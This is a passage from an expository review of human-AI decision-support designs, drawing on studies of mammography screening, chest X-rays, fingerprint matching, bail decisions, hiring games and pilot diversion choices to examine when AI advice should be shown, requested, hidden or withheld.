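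German screening centres used an alert of this kind in the PRAIM study. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women whom 119 radiologists screened between July 2021 and February 2023. In Germany two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either finds it suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall the woman. The AI's "safety net" applied to the 1.5% of scans that it rated most suspicious. A radiologist using the AI viewer first read these scans without any marks. If she called one normal, the viewer displayed an alert, outlined the suspicious area and prompted her to keep or change her answer.

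| Safety net in the AI group | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Screened with the AI viewer | 260,739 |
| AI rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist called it normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

Radiologists saw an alert on fewer than one scan in a hundred and accepted 48% of the alerts. There was about one cancer for every eleven alerts, so an alert was far more worth checking than an old CAD mark. Of the recalls that followed accepted alerts, 38% led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about 14% of all recalls in the AI group. The radiologists clearly did not just dismiss the alerts. It is too early to say whether they were right to reject the other 1,156, because a missed cancer may take two or three years to become apparent.

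The 204 cancers, or about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, are best read as an upper limit on what the alerts added. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, which is probably too strong. For 59% of the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer. The other may sometimes have called the same scan suspicious without help, and the conference would then have discussed the case anyway.

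After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was slightly lower with AI. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the safety net, because the AI viewer also had a feature that showed the AI's assessment first. Its worklist tagged the scans the AI classified as clearly normal, 59% of all scans in the AI group, before the radiologist opened them. PRAIM therefore tested the two features together, and radiologists saw the AI's assessment first on most scans and last on a few.

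The tags could have helped by freeing time for harder cases. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal, 30 seconds on those with no confident prediction and 99 seconds on safety-net scans. The tags could also have made radiologists careless. In the AI group, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 scans tagged normal, while in the control group they found 2.3 per 10,000 scans that the AI had rated normal. But they recalled slightly more of these women in the AI group, which would be surprising if they were reading less carefully. The figures come from only 45 cancers and are not adjusted for differences between the groups.

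Those differences were large, because radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it to read the scans tagged normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a convenient zoom function. This left more of the likely cancers in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues had to abandon their original analysis and give more weight to scans that were comparable in AI rating and pair of radiologists. The raw detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so much of the reported gain depends on this correction. Several checks support it, including one in which a made-up intervention correctly showed almost no effect, but random assignment would have been more convincing.

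Selective automation, in which no radiologist reads the scans tagged normal, might have done nearly as well with far less work. When the researchers recalculated the results on that basis, detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, recalls were 15% lower, and radiologists had 57% fewer scans to read. Radiologists would, however, have missed the 20 cancers they found among the tagged scans. The calculation assumes that they would read the remaining scans just as they did in the study, but removing the easy cases might change how they work.

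Withholding the AI's output until all the radiologists have finished also protects the first reading. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023), two radiologists read each mammogram as usual, and an AI then picked out further cases for review. This process led to additional cancer diagnoses. The reviewers of those further cases have no earlier answer of their own to defend, but the extra review takes more staff time.

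### How radiologists weigh an AI's probability

None of these designs will help much if radiologists misjudge how much weight to give an AI's prediction. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), first circulated in 2023, measured how radiologists use such predictions. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays drawn from 324 past patients. Each read some X-rays with probabilities from CheXpert, a 2019 AI model, and some without, and some with the patient's clinical history and some without. The researchers compared the answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

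The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Their own probabilities moved about 18% closer to the AI's predictions, so they were not ignoring it. The clinical history, which the AI never saw, made them about 4% more accurate. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference to these results, so a lack of reward probably does not explain them.

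Gains on some cases and losses on others cancel out in the average. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a condition a very low probability, but they made more wrong decisions with it than without it when the probability was intermediate. They also did better without the AI when their own reading had already made them confident that the condition was absent, while seeing its prediction helped when they were unsure.

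A person who understood the prediction perfectly could never lose accuracy on average by seeing it, because she could always disregard it. Agarwal and colleagues explain the losses with a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence. In words, it is

log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading).

A radiologist who reasons correctly has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only the evidence that the AI adds to her own reading. In the model that best fits the data, radiologists depart from this in two ways. They give the AI too little weight compared with their own reading (*b* < *d*), which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treat the AI's prediction as independent of what they have seen, although both come largely from the same X-ray.

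A hypothetical case shows how the second mistake can cause harm. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, so the odds are 1 to 4, and a shadow on the X-ray triples the odds to 3 to 4. The radiologist sees the shadow and puts the probability at 43%. The AI detects only the same shadow and also reports 43%. She has learned nothing new, so she should stay at 43%. If she treats the AI's reading as independent evidence, she triples the odds again and reaches 69%. Even if she gives the AI only half its proper weight (*b* = 0.5), she reaches about 56% and may order treatment that she would rightly have decided against.

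Underweighting alone could not cause such a loss. A radiologist who adjusted her assessment too little, but in the right direction, would gain less from the AI than she should, but seeing it would never make her worse off. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more might therefore backfire, because a higher *b* makes the double counting worse.

Recording a reading first does not obviously fix this. In one part of the experiment, 35 radiologists read fifty cases without the AI and then read the same cases with it. In the other parts, radiologists either saw each case only once or read it again after a break of at least two weeks, sometimes with the AI first. The researchers found no evidence that order affected diagnostic quality. But they did not randomly assign radiologists to AI-first and AI-second versions of the same task, so this is a weaker test of order than the veterinary study, despite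 the larger sample. A recorded reading is clearly useful here for measuring the radiologist's confidence before the system decides whether to reveal the prediction.

PRAIM's alerts appeared only after a radiologist had called a scan normal, and their results probably differ from these because the radiologists saw different kinds of predictions. The safety net alerted radiologists only for the most suspicious 1.5% of scans, whereas those in the chest X-ray experiment saw every prediction, including the many uncertain ones.

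Agarwal and colleagues also worked out who should decide each case, taking into account the cost of a radiologist's time. For most cases the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist without the AI. A radiologist with the AI was rarely the best choice, but would be for many more cases if radiologists combined the evidence correctly. Briefing them may not be enough to achieve this, because the participants had already learned how accurate the AI was, studied fifty example X-rays with its output, and answered questions to show that they understood the instructions before they started.

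## Advice shown only when the reviewer asks

In the chest X-ray experiment, the AI's prediction helped radiologists when they were unsure and could hurt when they were confident, so a hospital might show it only when they ask. But a reviewer may then finish a case without seeing that the AI disagrees with her, and so miss a sign that she made a mistake. An answer-first design avoids this because it always shows the advice in the end.

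Team accuracy depends on which cases the reviewer asks about. Suppose she is right 75% of the time alone, always accepts the advice of an AI that is right 92% of the time, and asks for it on half of her cases. If she picks those cases at random, team accuracy is 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 83.5%. If all the mistakes she would have made alone are in the half she asks about, it is 96%, four points better than the AI alone. If they are all in the other half, it is 71%, four points worse than she would have done alone.

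A reviewer can't see which cases she will get wrong, only how confident she feels. If *q* is her confidence in her own answer and *k* is the effort of asking, she will ask when

(*p* − *q*)·*B* > *k*,

where *p* is the AI's accuracy and *B* the reward for a correct decision, as in the checking rule. With *p* = 0.92, *B* = 1 and *k* = 0.03, she asks whenever she feels less than 89% sure. If she feels 90% sure on a group of cases where she is right only 60% of the time, she never asks about them and gives up 32 points of accuracy. An underconfident reviewer with the same AI loses only some extra clicks.

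### A click on a suspicious spot

In *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (2010), Samulski, Hupse and colleagues argued that showing CAD marks after an unaided reading addressed the wrong problem, because radiologists often look at a cancer and misjudge it, and a mark on a spot they have already dismissed may not change their minds. Their system instead kept each mark hidden until the reader clicked on that spot. If the software had flagged it, a coloured outline appeared with a score for how likely it was to be malignant.

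Four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists with some skill in reading mammograms read 120 cases from the Dutch screening programme, once with the software and once without. In 40 of the cases, the original screening had missed a cancer. Readers marked suspicious spots and scored each one from 0 to 100. The table gives the share of cancers they located, averaged over cut-offs that would recall at most 10% of the healthy women. The last column shows the result of averaging the reader's score with the software's, using only the spots the reader had reported.

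| | Without CAD | CAD on request | Scores combined by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| Non-radiologists | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| All nine readers | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.9% |

The overall gain was statistically significant, and reading took about 85 seconds per case with or without the software. But most of the gain came from the non-radiologists. One of the four radiologists did worse with the software, and as a group they gained less than they would have from the formula. Four people are too few for a firm conclusion, but radiologists who ask for a score still seem to have trouble deciding how much weight to give it.

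Hupse, Samulski and colleagues compared on-request computer marks with ordinary prompts in *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (2013). Nine screening radiologists and three residents twice read 200 digital mammograms, 80 of them with cancer. In one reading, they recorded their findings, then displayed the prompts and could revise what they had recorded. In the other, they clicked to request marks while reading. Their score for locating cancers while recalling few healthy women was 0.57 unaided and no better after they saw the prompts, but 0.62 with marks on request.

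This is weaker evidence for on-request advice than it looks. The reported significance test compares on-request marks with unaided reading, and the unaided findings came from the session in which readers knew that prompts would follow, so they may have read a little less carefully. Yee's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* also describes the prompts as bare outlines, whereas the on-request marks came with a suspiciousness score, which may have helped as much as having to ask for the marks.

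Hupse and colleagues thought readers may have benefited from seeing fewer false marks, because most readers clicked on only a few spots. According to Health Imaging, a trade news site, the effect varied widely between readers, and the more experienced ones gained little or nothing. False marks may also distract readers less now, which would make hiding them less useful. In a study led by Adnan Taib at the University of Nottingham, reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), radiologists looked at cases with false AI marks for slightly less time than unaided radiologists did (54 seconds against 56) and correctly cleared more of them (39% against 21%).

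Clicking for advice can't help readers with a cancer they haven't noticed. In the 2010 study, the radiologists on average neither clicked on nor reported 6.5 of the 41 regions that the software had correctly marked. The non-radiologists passed over 3.8, perhaps because they clicked on more of the software's marks (56% against 46%). But more clicking did not bring larger gains. The reader who improved most clicked on only 196 of the 587 marked regions, while another clicked on 500 and improved less than half as much.

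Asking was little burden for these readers. In a pilot of the same idea, Karssemeijer, Samulski and colleagues (2008) found that readers probed an average of 13.6 locations per case without taking longer. In another study, Karssemeijer and colleagues used records of the clicks to distinguish cancers that readers had overlooked from those they had examined and misjudged.

### Who asks a generative AI

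Radiologists clicked on particular spots during an inspection, but people using a chatbot usually decide whether to ask about a whole task, and their general opinion of themselves and of the AI influences that decision more. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 200 Americans planned four events, including a staff retreat and a dinner party. They could click to see a plan that GPT-4 had written in advance, and the most complete plan for each event won $10.

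Participants asked for the AI's plan on 81% of events. Of the 200, 126 asked every time and 16 never did. People asked more if they had little confidence in their own planning or a lot of confidence in the AI's information. The published coefficients imply that a one-standard-deviation rise in self-confidence cut the odds of asking by about 80%, while the same rise in confidence in the AI multiplied the odds by about five. People who often used generative AI in daily life asked no more than others. Age and education made no significant difference, and men asked slightly less often than women.

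Asking for advice and relying on it were partly separate. Colombatto and colleagues measured reliance by how closely the text of a participant's plan resembled the AI's. Frequent users of generative AI relied on the advice slightly more, though they did not ask for it more often. Participants' views of how helpful the AI was for planning predicted how often they asked for advice, but not how much of it they used. A designer who counts requests therefore learns something about reviewers' opinions of the AI but little about how critically they read its answers.

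In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) varied the effort needed to get advice. For a university course assignment, 69 people forecast figures such as the number of applications to a city grant programme. Advice from a system labelled "enterprise AI" was always visible. In ten rounds, participants could also get advice from a "personal AI" by typing a code within eight or ten seconds. They obtained this advice in 50.7% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 24.6% when it had ten.

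Many of the people who went without advice had tried to get it. Attempts fell only from 53.6% to 42.4%, and when people had eight seconds to type ten characters, 31 of 58 attempts failed. Everyone was given the codes in the same order and with different tasks, so the study can't isolate the effect of code length. But it shows that an extra step can exclude people who want advice as well as people who don't.

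It also shows that people differed widely in how often they obtained advice. Twenty of the 69 never obtained the personal AI's advice, and three obtained it in all ten rounds. In the two rounds with the shortest code, 28 people got it neither time, 12 once and 29 both times. If everyone had been equally likely to get it, independently in each round, about 34 would have got it once. An organisation that sees requests on half of all cases may therefore have some reviewers who nearly always ask and others who almost never do, rather than many who each ask selectively.

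Optional advice also makes it harder for anyone else to advise the same person. Liu and Sinchaisri model an organisation that knows the right answer and what the personal AI will recommend, but not whether the employee will look. If she always looks or never does, the organisation can adjust its own recommendation so that she ends up with the right answer. If she looks with probability *a*, the smallest average squared error it can achieve is

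*a*(1 − *a*)*t*² / [(1 − *a*)(1 + *t*)² + *a*] × (personal AI's error)²,

where *t* is the weight she gives the personal AI relative to the combined weight of the organisation's advice and her own view. The experiment put *t* at about 0.39. Suppose the personal AI's figure is 40 too high and half the employees look at it. The organisation's best recommendation leaves those who don't look about 5 too low and those who do about 7 too high.

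### People who always ask

If a reviewer always asks, on-request advice can improve on ordinary advice only if asking changes how she uses the answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) test this fairly closely in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer. They chose questions that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

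In the third study, 843 people answered either without AI or with AI advice on request. The fourth, with 853 people, was the same except that the advice appeared automatically. In each study, half the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

| | Correct, no money | Declined, no money | Correct, money at stake | Declined, money at stake |
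|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (third study) | 28% | 32% | 27% | 41% |
| Advice on request | 11% | 2% | 16% | 8% |
| No AI (fourth study) | 27% | 35% | 27% | 39% |
| Advice shown automatically | 7% | 1% | 14% | 7% |

People who could choose whether to see the AI's advice were only a few points more accurate than people who saw it automatically. When no money was at stake, they asked for advice on an average of 5.27 of the six questions, so having the choice made little practical difference. The small gain in accuracy may still be a real benefit of having to ask. Marcoccia and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the two studies, but results without AI were similar in both, which makes the comparison reasonable.

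When money was at stake, requests fell to an average of 4.53 out of six and accuracy rose, but it stayed well below that of people without AI. At the rates in the table, participants with advice on request lost an average of about 6 cents per question, while those without AI lost half a cent. Participants had no obvious way of knowing how bad the advice was. In an earlier experiment in the series, access to the AI raised people's average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100, while their share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

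We can learn little from these results about accurate advice. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried GPT-5.5 and other recent models on the same questions. All of them failed on the hardest question but were often right on the rest, so people using those models might have been wise to ask. Higher financial stakes made people ask for advice less, which helped when the AI was nearly always wrong. If the AI is better than the reviewer, asking less will reduce accuracy on the cases that matter most.

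People who asked for a plan in Colombatto and colleagues' study also didn't treat it with much suspicion. Of the plans they submitted, 53% were over 80% similar to the AI's, compared with 25% in a second study, where the researchers gave the advice to people chosen at random. Part of the gap must come from the different people involved, and the researchers had also removed more steps from the AI's plans. Still, these results don't suggest that having to ask made people more critical of the answer.

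### Asking when help is needed

On-request advice relies on people asking when they need help. The main signal they have is their own confidence, which was a poor guide in Colombatto and colleagues' planning studies. In the first study, a one-standard-deviation rise in self-confidence went with about 80% lower odds of asking. In the second, a rise of that size went with plans that were only about 3 percentage points more complete.

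The people who declined advice also did badly. Their plans covered 27% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 55% for people who asked. Some of that gap comes from the advice itself, which was very detailed. But in the second study, people assigned to work without advice covered 44%. If people declined because they could manage alone, their plans should have been better than those of people who had no choice. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies differed in their participants and some details, and GPT-4 scored the plans. Some of those who declined may have wanted to finish quickly. Offering advice only on request can't make someone who neither asks nor thinks try harder, and it leaves them without advice that would have made up for some of the missing effort.

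People who worked without advice wrote worse plans overall, but they were less likely to repeat the AI's omissions. Colombatto and colleagues had secretly removed an important step from each of the AI's plans. When people could decline the advice, 30% of the plans written without it included the missing step, against 15% of the plans written with it. In the second study, which assigned people at random and removed three steps, the gap was smaller but in the same direction (25% against 18%).

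None of this directly shows that people fail to ask on the cases they get wrong. To test that, researchers would need to record each person's unaided answer on every case before that person decided whether to ask. Recording the answer might itself change the decision, as it may have for the veterinary radiologists deciding whether to ask a colleague.

The 2010 mammography study comes closer, because radiologists neither clicked on nor reported 6.5 correctly marked regions, so help was available and they didn't ask for it. Samulski and colleagues suggested displaying the most suspicious unclicked regions after the reading. PRAIM's safety net later did something similar for whole scans. Both designs let the reader work alone at first but don't rely on her to recognise that she needs help.

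## Hiding part of the output, or advising on some cases only

When advice is given only on request, the reviewer chooses which cases get it, but she often can't tell when she needs help. A designer can make that choice instead, by hiding one part of the output on every case or all of it on some cases. Hiding only part might make sense for fingerprint databases, because examiners could not search millions of prints without the system but may decide better without seeing some of its output.

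### A ranked list of fingerprints

When police search a database for a fingerprint from a crime scene, an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS) returns a list of similar prints, ranked by similarity score. An examiner compares the candidates with the crime-scene print and decides whether each one matches, does not match or is too unclear to judge. The ranking is a second piece of advice, in addition to the list, because it indicates which candidate is most likely to match.

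Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, tested the effect of rank by moving the true match up and down the list. They gave 23 examiners 3,680 lists as part of their normal casework, for a total of 55,200 comparisons, or 15 per list. The position of the true match affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called it inconclusive. Examiners were also more likely to declare a false match with a print near the top, even when the true match was further down.

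The missed matches are clearer evidence because the researchers changed the position of the correct print. The false matches could partly reflect similarity, if the wrong candidates near the top were also the most similar prints. But false matches are the more serious error because they can implicate an innocent person.

The proposed remedy is for the laboratory to shuffle the list, hide the ranks and scores, and have the examiner document the features of the crime-scene print before looking at any candidate. Shuffling and hiding are meant to reduce the ranking's influence on the examiner. The examiner documents the crime-scene print first because someone who has already seen a clear candidate print may start to find its features in a smudged one. A laboratory can add this step without changing its software.

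How much time shuffling adds depends on how examiners work. If the true match is usually first and the examiner stops on finding it, an ordinary list takes about one comparison. In a shuffled list of 15, the match is in eighth place on average, so the examiner makes about seven more comparisons. If the laboratory already requires examiners to compare all 15, shuffling adds no comparisons. Documentation takes time on every print, although examiners have to study the print at some point anyway.

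Hiding the score also discards real evidence. But the software calculates the score from the same ridges the examiner is looking at, so an examiner who treats it as independent support makes the same mistake as the radiologists who double-counted the AI's reading of an X-ray. The experiment measured the effect of rank and did not test shuffling, so it gives a good reason to try shuffling but no estimate of how many errors that would prevent.

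### When a recommendation makes an error feel worse

An examiner may misjudge how much a high rank means, but *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) describes a distortion that can occur even when the reviewer understands the advice perfectly. Its main example is a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Releasing someone who then commits a crime is a mistake, and it may feel worse to her if an algorithm had recommended jail, because the mistake is then harder to defend.

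Let *J* be the cost of jailing a defendant who would have behaved, *R* the cost of releasing one who offends or fails to appear, and Δ the extra loss the judge feels if she makes that second mistake against a recommendation to jail. After such a recommendation, she releases the defendant only if

P(offends or fails to appear) ≤ *J* / (*J* + *R* + Δ).

The probability already includes everything she has learned from the recommendation. With *J* = *R* = 1 and Δ = 0, she releases anyone whose risk is at most 50%. If Δ = 2, so that the mistake feels three times as bad, the limit falls to 25%. She will then jail a defendant whose risk she correctly estimates at 40%, even though release is the better decision given the costs that matter to everyone else.

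McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons to expect this. Institutions may audit or blame people who override a recommendation and turn out to be wrong. People also generally dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and they measure both from the recommendation. The pressure is often one-sided because nobody sees how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released, so an unnecessary jailing attracts little scrutiny. McLaughlin and Spiess also cite a 2023 study by Albright, which found that recommendations change how judges weigh risks in bail decisions. Almog's freelancers faced the opposite pressure, since their evaluators marked them down for following the AI. Which pressure is stronger will depend on what the evaluator sees and punishes.

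Withholding a recommendation can help because the judge then has none to defy. In one of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, the judge and the algorithm each receive one independent signal, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance of a bad outcome is the average of the two signals. The algorithm's risk score reveals its signal exactly, and the judge reads a signal above one half as a recommendation to jail. The table shows the results for *J* = *R* = 1.

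| What the judge sees | Extra loss Δ | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No scores | – | 62.5% |
| Every score | 0 | 66.7% |
| Every score | 2 | 64.6% |
| All but the middle 41% of scores | 2 | 66.0% |
| All but the middle 41% of scores | 0 | 66.4% |

With Δ = 2 and every score shown, the judge never releases anyone whose score leans toward jail, however strongly her own information favors release. Hiding the middle scores lets her use that information in the cases where the algorithm contributes least. Accuracy rises by 1.4 points, which recovers about two thirds of the accuracy lost to the distortion. A judge who felt no extra loss would do slightly worse with the middle scores hidden, because she would lose useful information.

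The hidden band has to include scores on both sides of the middle. If the algorithm hid only scores that leaned slightly toward jail, the judge would soon learn that a missing score meant "probably jail", and the pressure could return. The calculation also assumes that she feels no extra loss when the score is missing, which may not be true if an auditor can look the score up later.

In the model, withholding recommendations can help, and in some settings any recommendation is worse than none, but the model doesn't include an estimate of Δ for a real court or hospital. Agarwal and colleagues found that intermediate probabilities led radiologists to more wrong decisions, which is some separate support for hiding middling scores, although they blame faulty reasoning about the evidence and not fear of blame. Where blame is the problem, an organisation could deal with it more directly, and without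 losing information, by reviewing bad outcomes in the same way whether or not the decision followed the recommendation.

### A hiring game with missing recommendations

McLaughlin and Spiess then tested selective recommendations on people. In the game they registered as *An Online Experiment on Compliance to Recommendation Algorithms in a Hiring Task* (2023), each participant decides whether to hire 25 invented applicants. Participants see which job each person has applied for and know that all of the engineering applicants are good, as are 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. The algorithm's only input is the applicant's personality type. McLaughlin and Spiess planned to recruit 1,500 people and divide them among seven designs, one of which gave no recommendations.

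The ordinary algorithm recommended hiring if at least half the applicants with that personality type were good. This can be bad advice. Suppose a type is shared by five engineers, all good, and five communications applicants, one of whom is good. Six of the ten are good, so the algorithm recommends hiring. The participant was going to hire the engineers anyway, so the recommendation can only change her mind about the communications applicants. If she follows it, she hires four bad ones and gets six of the ten decisions right.

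The researchers designed two corrections. One calculates the recommendation without the engineers, since participants need no help with them. In this example the recommendation becomes "don't hire", which a sensible participant ignores for engineers and follows for the rest, getting nine out of ten right. The other withholds a recommendation if it would do harm in the cases where it is likely to change the decision. It sends "hire" only if at least half the communications applicants of that type are good, because those are the ones a participant would otherwise reject. It sends "don't hire" only if at least half the engineering and sales applicants of that type are bad. Here it would send neither recommendation, and the participant would hire the engineers, reject the others and again get nine right.

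Some participants had an algorithm with one correction, and others had one with both. Another group received the same recommendations as the group with both corrections, but from a rule based on simple cut-offs. This tests whether people use the same recommendation differently when they believe the algorithm arrived at it in another way.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, report that people did better with recommendations designed to complement what they knew than with recommendations aimed at the best hiring decision. The best algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would follow only some of its recommendations, so that it affected only the cases where they were uncertain. People using it outperformed both unaided people and the best result an algorithm could achieve alone, which few of the designs in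 the earlier sections achieved.

The game favoured teamwork, however, because the person and the algorithm each had information that the other lacked, and participants knew exactly when they could ignore the advice. A doctor has no guarantee that she is right about every patient of a certain kind. It is also unclear how much withholding advice contributed to the result, because the designs that withheld recommendations and one that always gave them both set aside cases where people were already certain. The result is good evidence for planning advice around the reviewer's knowledge, but weaker evidence for withholding advice.

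Outside a game, designers have to learn what reviewers already know. For designers who have only records of unaided decisions, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest training the algorithm on the mistakes people made rather than just to predict outcomes. This assumes that people are more willing to follow advice in cases they would otherwise have decided badly. Colombatto and colleagues' planning studies give some reason to doubt this, because people's confidence was a poor guide to how well they did.

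Withholding advice may also change how people handle the cases without it. Suppose an AI advises on 80% of cases and is right on 95% of them, and the reviewer always follows it. On the other 20%, she was right 60% of the time before the AI arrived. The team's expected accuracy is then 88%. If working alone makes her more careful and raises her accuracy on those cases to 75%, the team reaches 91%. If she is out of practice and her accuracy drops to 45%, the team gets 85%. A designer can't tell from old records which will happen and has to try the system on people.

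McLaughlin and Spiess cite Noti and Chen (2023), who found that withholding some advice made people rely more on the advice they did get, and that a system could use this effect to improve accuracy. Greater reliance helps if the system gives advice only when it is right, but it would make any remaining errors harder to catch.

### Advice only when it is worth the interruption

So far, the reason for withholding advice has been to protect the reviewer's judgment. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, also consider the reviewer's time. They assume that the expert answers before seeing the advice, so it can improve her decision only if it contradicts her first answer, but every contradiction takes time to resolve. They compare this with having two radiologists read each scan, which improves accuracy but never became common in the United States because of its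 cost.

The AI system TeamRules is trained to advise an expert only when the expected improvement in the decision justifies the time. It learns a set of readable rules, each with a recommendation and a confidence level. Training takes account of how likely the advice is to be right, where this particular expert tends to go wrong, and how likely the expert is to accept advice that contradicts them, given how confident the expert and the system each are. The organisation sets how much of the expert's time a better decision is worth.

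A simplified version shows how these parts fit together. Suppose there are two possible answers and the AI disagrees with the expert. The AI is right with probability *r*, so the expert is right with probability 1 − *r*, and switching improves accuracy by 2*r* − 1 on average. If the expert accepts the advice with probability *a*, a correct decision is worth *B* and a disagreement costs *k* in time, the AI should speak when

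*a*(2*r* − 1)*B* > *k*.

With *r* = 0.8, *a* = 0.5 and *B* = 1, giving advice is worth 0.30, well above its cost of *k* = 0.10. If the expert accepts only one contradiction in ten, the same advice is worth 0.06, so the AI withholds it, even though it would be right in four out of five such disagreements. The rule resembles the reviewer's own rule for asking, but the system makes the estimates and gives less weight to advice that the expert is likely to reject.

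Wolczynski and colleagues tested their approach on real data sets with simulated experts. They report that it added more value than the alternatives and avoided making the expert worse off than working alone. The usual kind of AI adviser, trained to be as accurate as possible by itself, caused the largest losses. This test checks that the method works when its description of people is roughly right, but it does not show that real experts would decide better, because they might behave differently once they knew how the system worked.

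Silence is the main difficulty, since it can mean that the AI agrees with the expert, has nothing useful to add, or disagrees but is unlikely to persuade her. An expert who takes silence as approval may put less effort into her first answer, which would also make the system's estimates of her accuracy out of date. Training the system to give advice that people will accept carries another risk. Wolczynski and colleagues want advice to be convincing as well as accurate, which makes sense if the system's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. If that confidence is too high, the system will give advice in just the cases where it can persuade people of something wrong.

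The method also gives less help to stubborn experts, who may need it most. That could be the right choice for a hospital trying to save time in the short term, but to help an expert learn when to change her mind, the hospital would need to show her some of the cases where she disagrees with the AI and is wrong.

### Showing the analysis and hiding the answer

A system can instead hide its conclusion on every case and still show much of the analysis behind it. A tool by Lindvall and colleagues, for example, guides pathologists to regions of a tissue image that may contain a tumour, without showing whether the model classified them as tumour or how confident it was. The researchers set it to flag too much rather than too little, so a pathologist who finds nothing in the flagged regions can be fairly sure that the rest is clear.

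Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, who describe that tool, tried a similar idea on 32 professional pilots. In a flight simulator, each pilot had to choose a diversion airport in three emergencies. Everyone had a table of nearby airports with their weather, runways and distance, and the researchers assigned eight pilots to each of four versions:

- No AI: the table appeared once the emergency began.
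- Recommendations: the system also ranked the airports and recommended up to three.
- Hints: the system recommended nothing but marked possible problems, such as a wet runway, in yellow or red. Pilots could use it throughout the flight, so they could plan ahead.
- Hints, then recommendations: pilots had the hints during normal flight and the recommendations in an emergency.

The recommendations came from a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand, not from a trained model. In the third emergency, a power cut closes Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The system recommended Hanover, which is close and has good ground connections. It did not account for the many other Hamburg flights that would also divert there, as happened in the real event on which the scenario was based. Pilots knew that the system used only the information in the table.

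| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Hints | 4 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

The recommendations clearly did harm in this case. The difference from the version without AI is statistically significant despite the small groups (*p* = 0.02), and the only two pilots in the recommendations group who thought about traffic had ignored the recommendations while forming their own view. Both versions with hints did better than recommendations alone, but an exact test gives *p* ≈ 0.30 for six against four and *p* ≈ 0.16 for six against three, so either improvement could easily be chance. Neither version with hints did as well as the plain table.

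Even with the answer hidden, the hints had some of the same effect as showing it. A display that marks problems at every airport except one comes close to recommending that one. The system marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, and many pilots who saw the mark found it hard to ignore, even though they considered the runway safe. Pilots using the plain table dismissed the runway in a few words or did not mention it.

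In the other two emergencies, nearly all the pilots chose the same airport whichever version they had, so those emergencies provide little evidence about the quality of decisions. The evidence on overreliance therefore comes from one decision per pilot, in a scenario that the researchers designed to expose a gap in the system. The study had no case where the recommendation was right and the pilot would have missed that option without it. Hiding the recommendation in such a case could reduce accuracy.

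Hiding the recommendation did not slow pilots down, although the researchers had expected it to. After an engine failure, pilots with hints decided 99 seconds faster on average than pilots without AI, and those with hints followed by recommendations decided 119 seconds faster. Pilots with recommendations alone were 85 seconds faster, but this result is less certain. In the medical emergency, pilots who had hints before the recommendation were about 82 seconds faster than those with only the recommendation, though this could also be chance. Many had already chosen Casablanca in case something urgent happened, so the recommendation only had to confirm their plan. Hamburg's closure was not urgent, and pilots took about equally long with each version.

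Seventeen of the 32 pilots found the recommendations helpful or wanted them added, and eleven rejected them or saw no use for them. All the pilots accepted the hints. But 30 said the greatest benefit was having so much information in one place, which the version without AI also provided.

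## Recruiters given a less accurate AI

The pilots' hints withheld the system's conclusion without degrading its analysis. An employer can instead show advice on every case but lower its accuracy, so that reviewers know there are errors worth looking for. Most of the evidence for this comes from Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Dell'Acqua built a model in which a more accurate AI can lead to worse final decisions, then hired professional recruiters to test it.

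### A model of when recruiters make an effort

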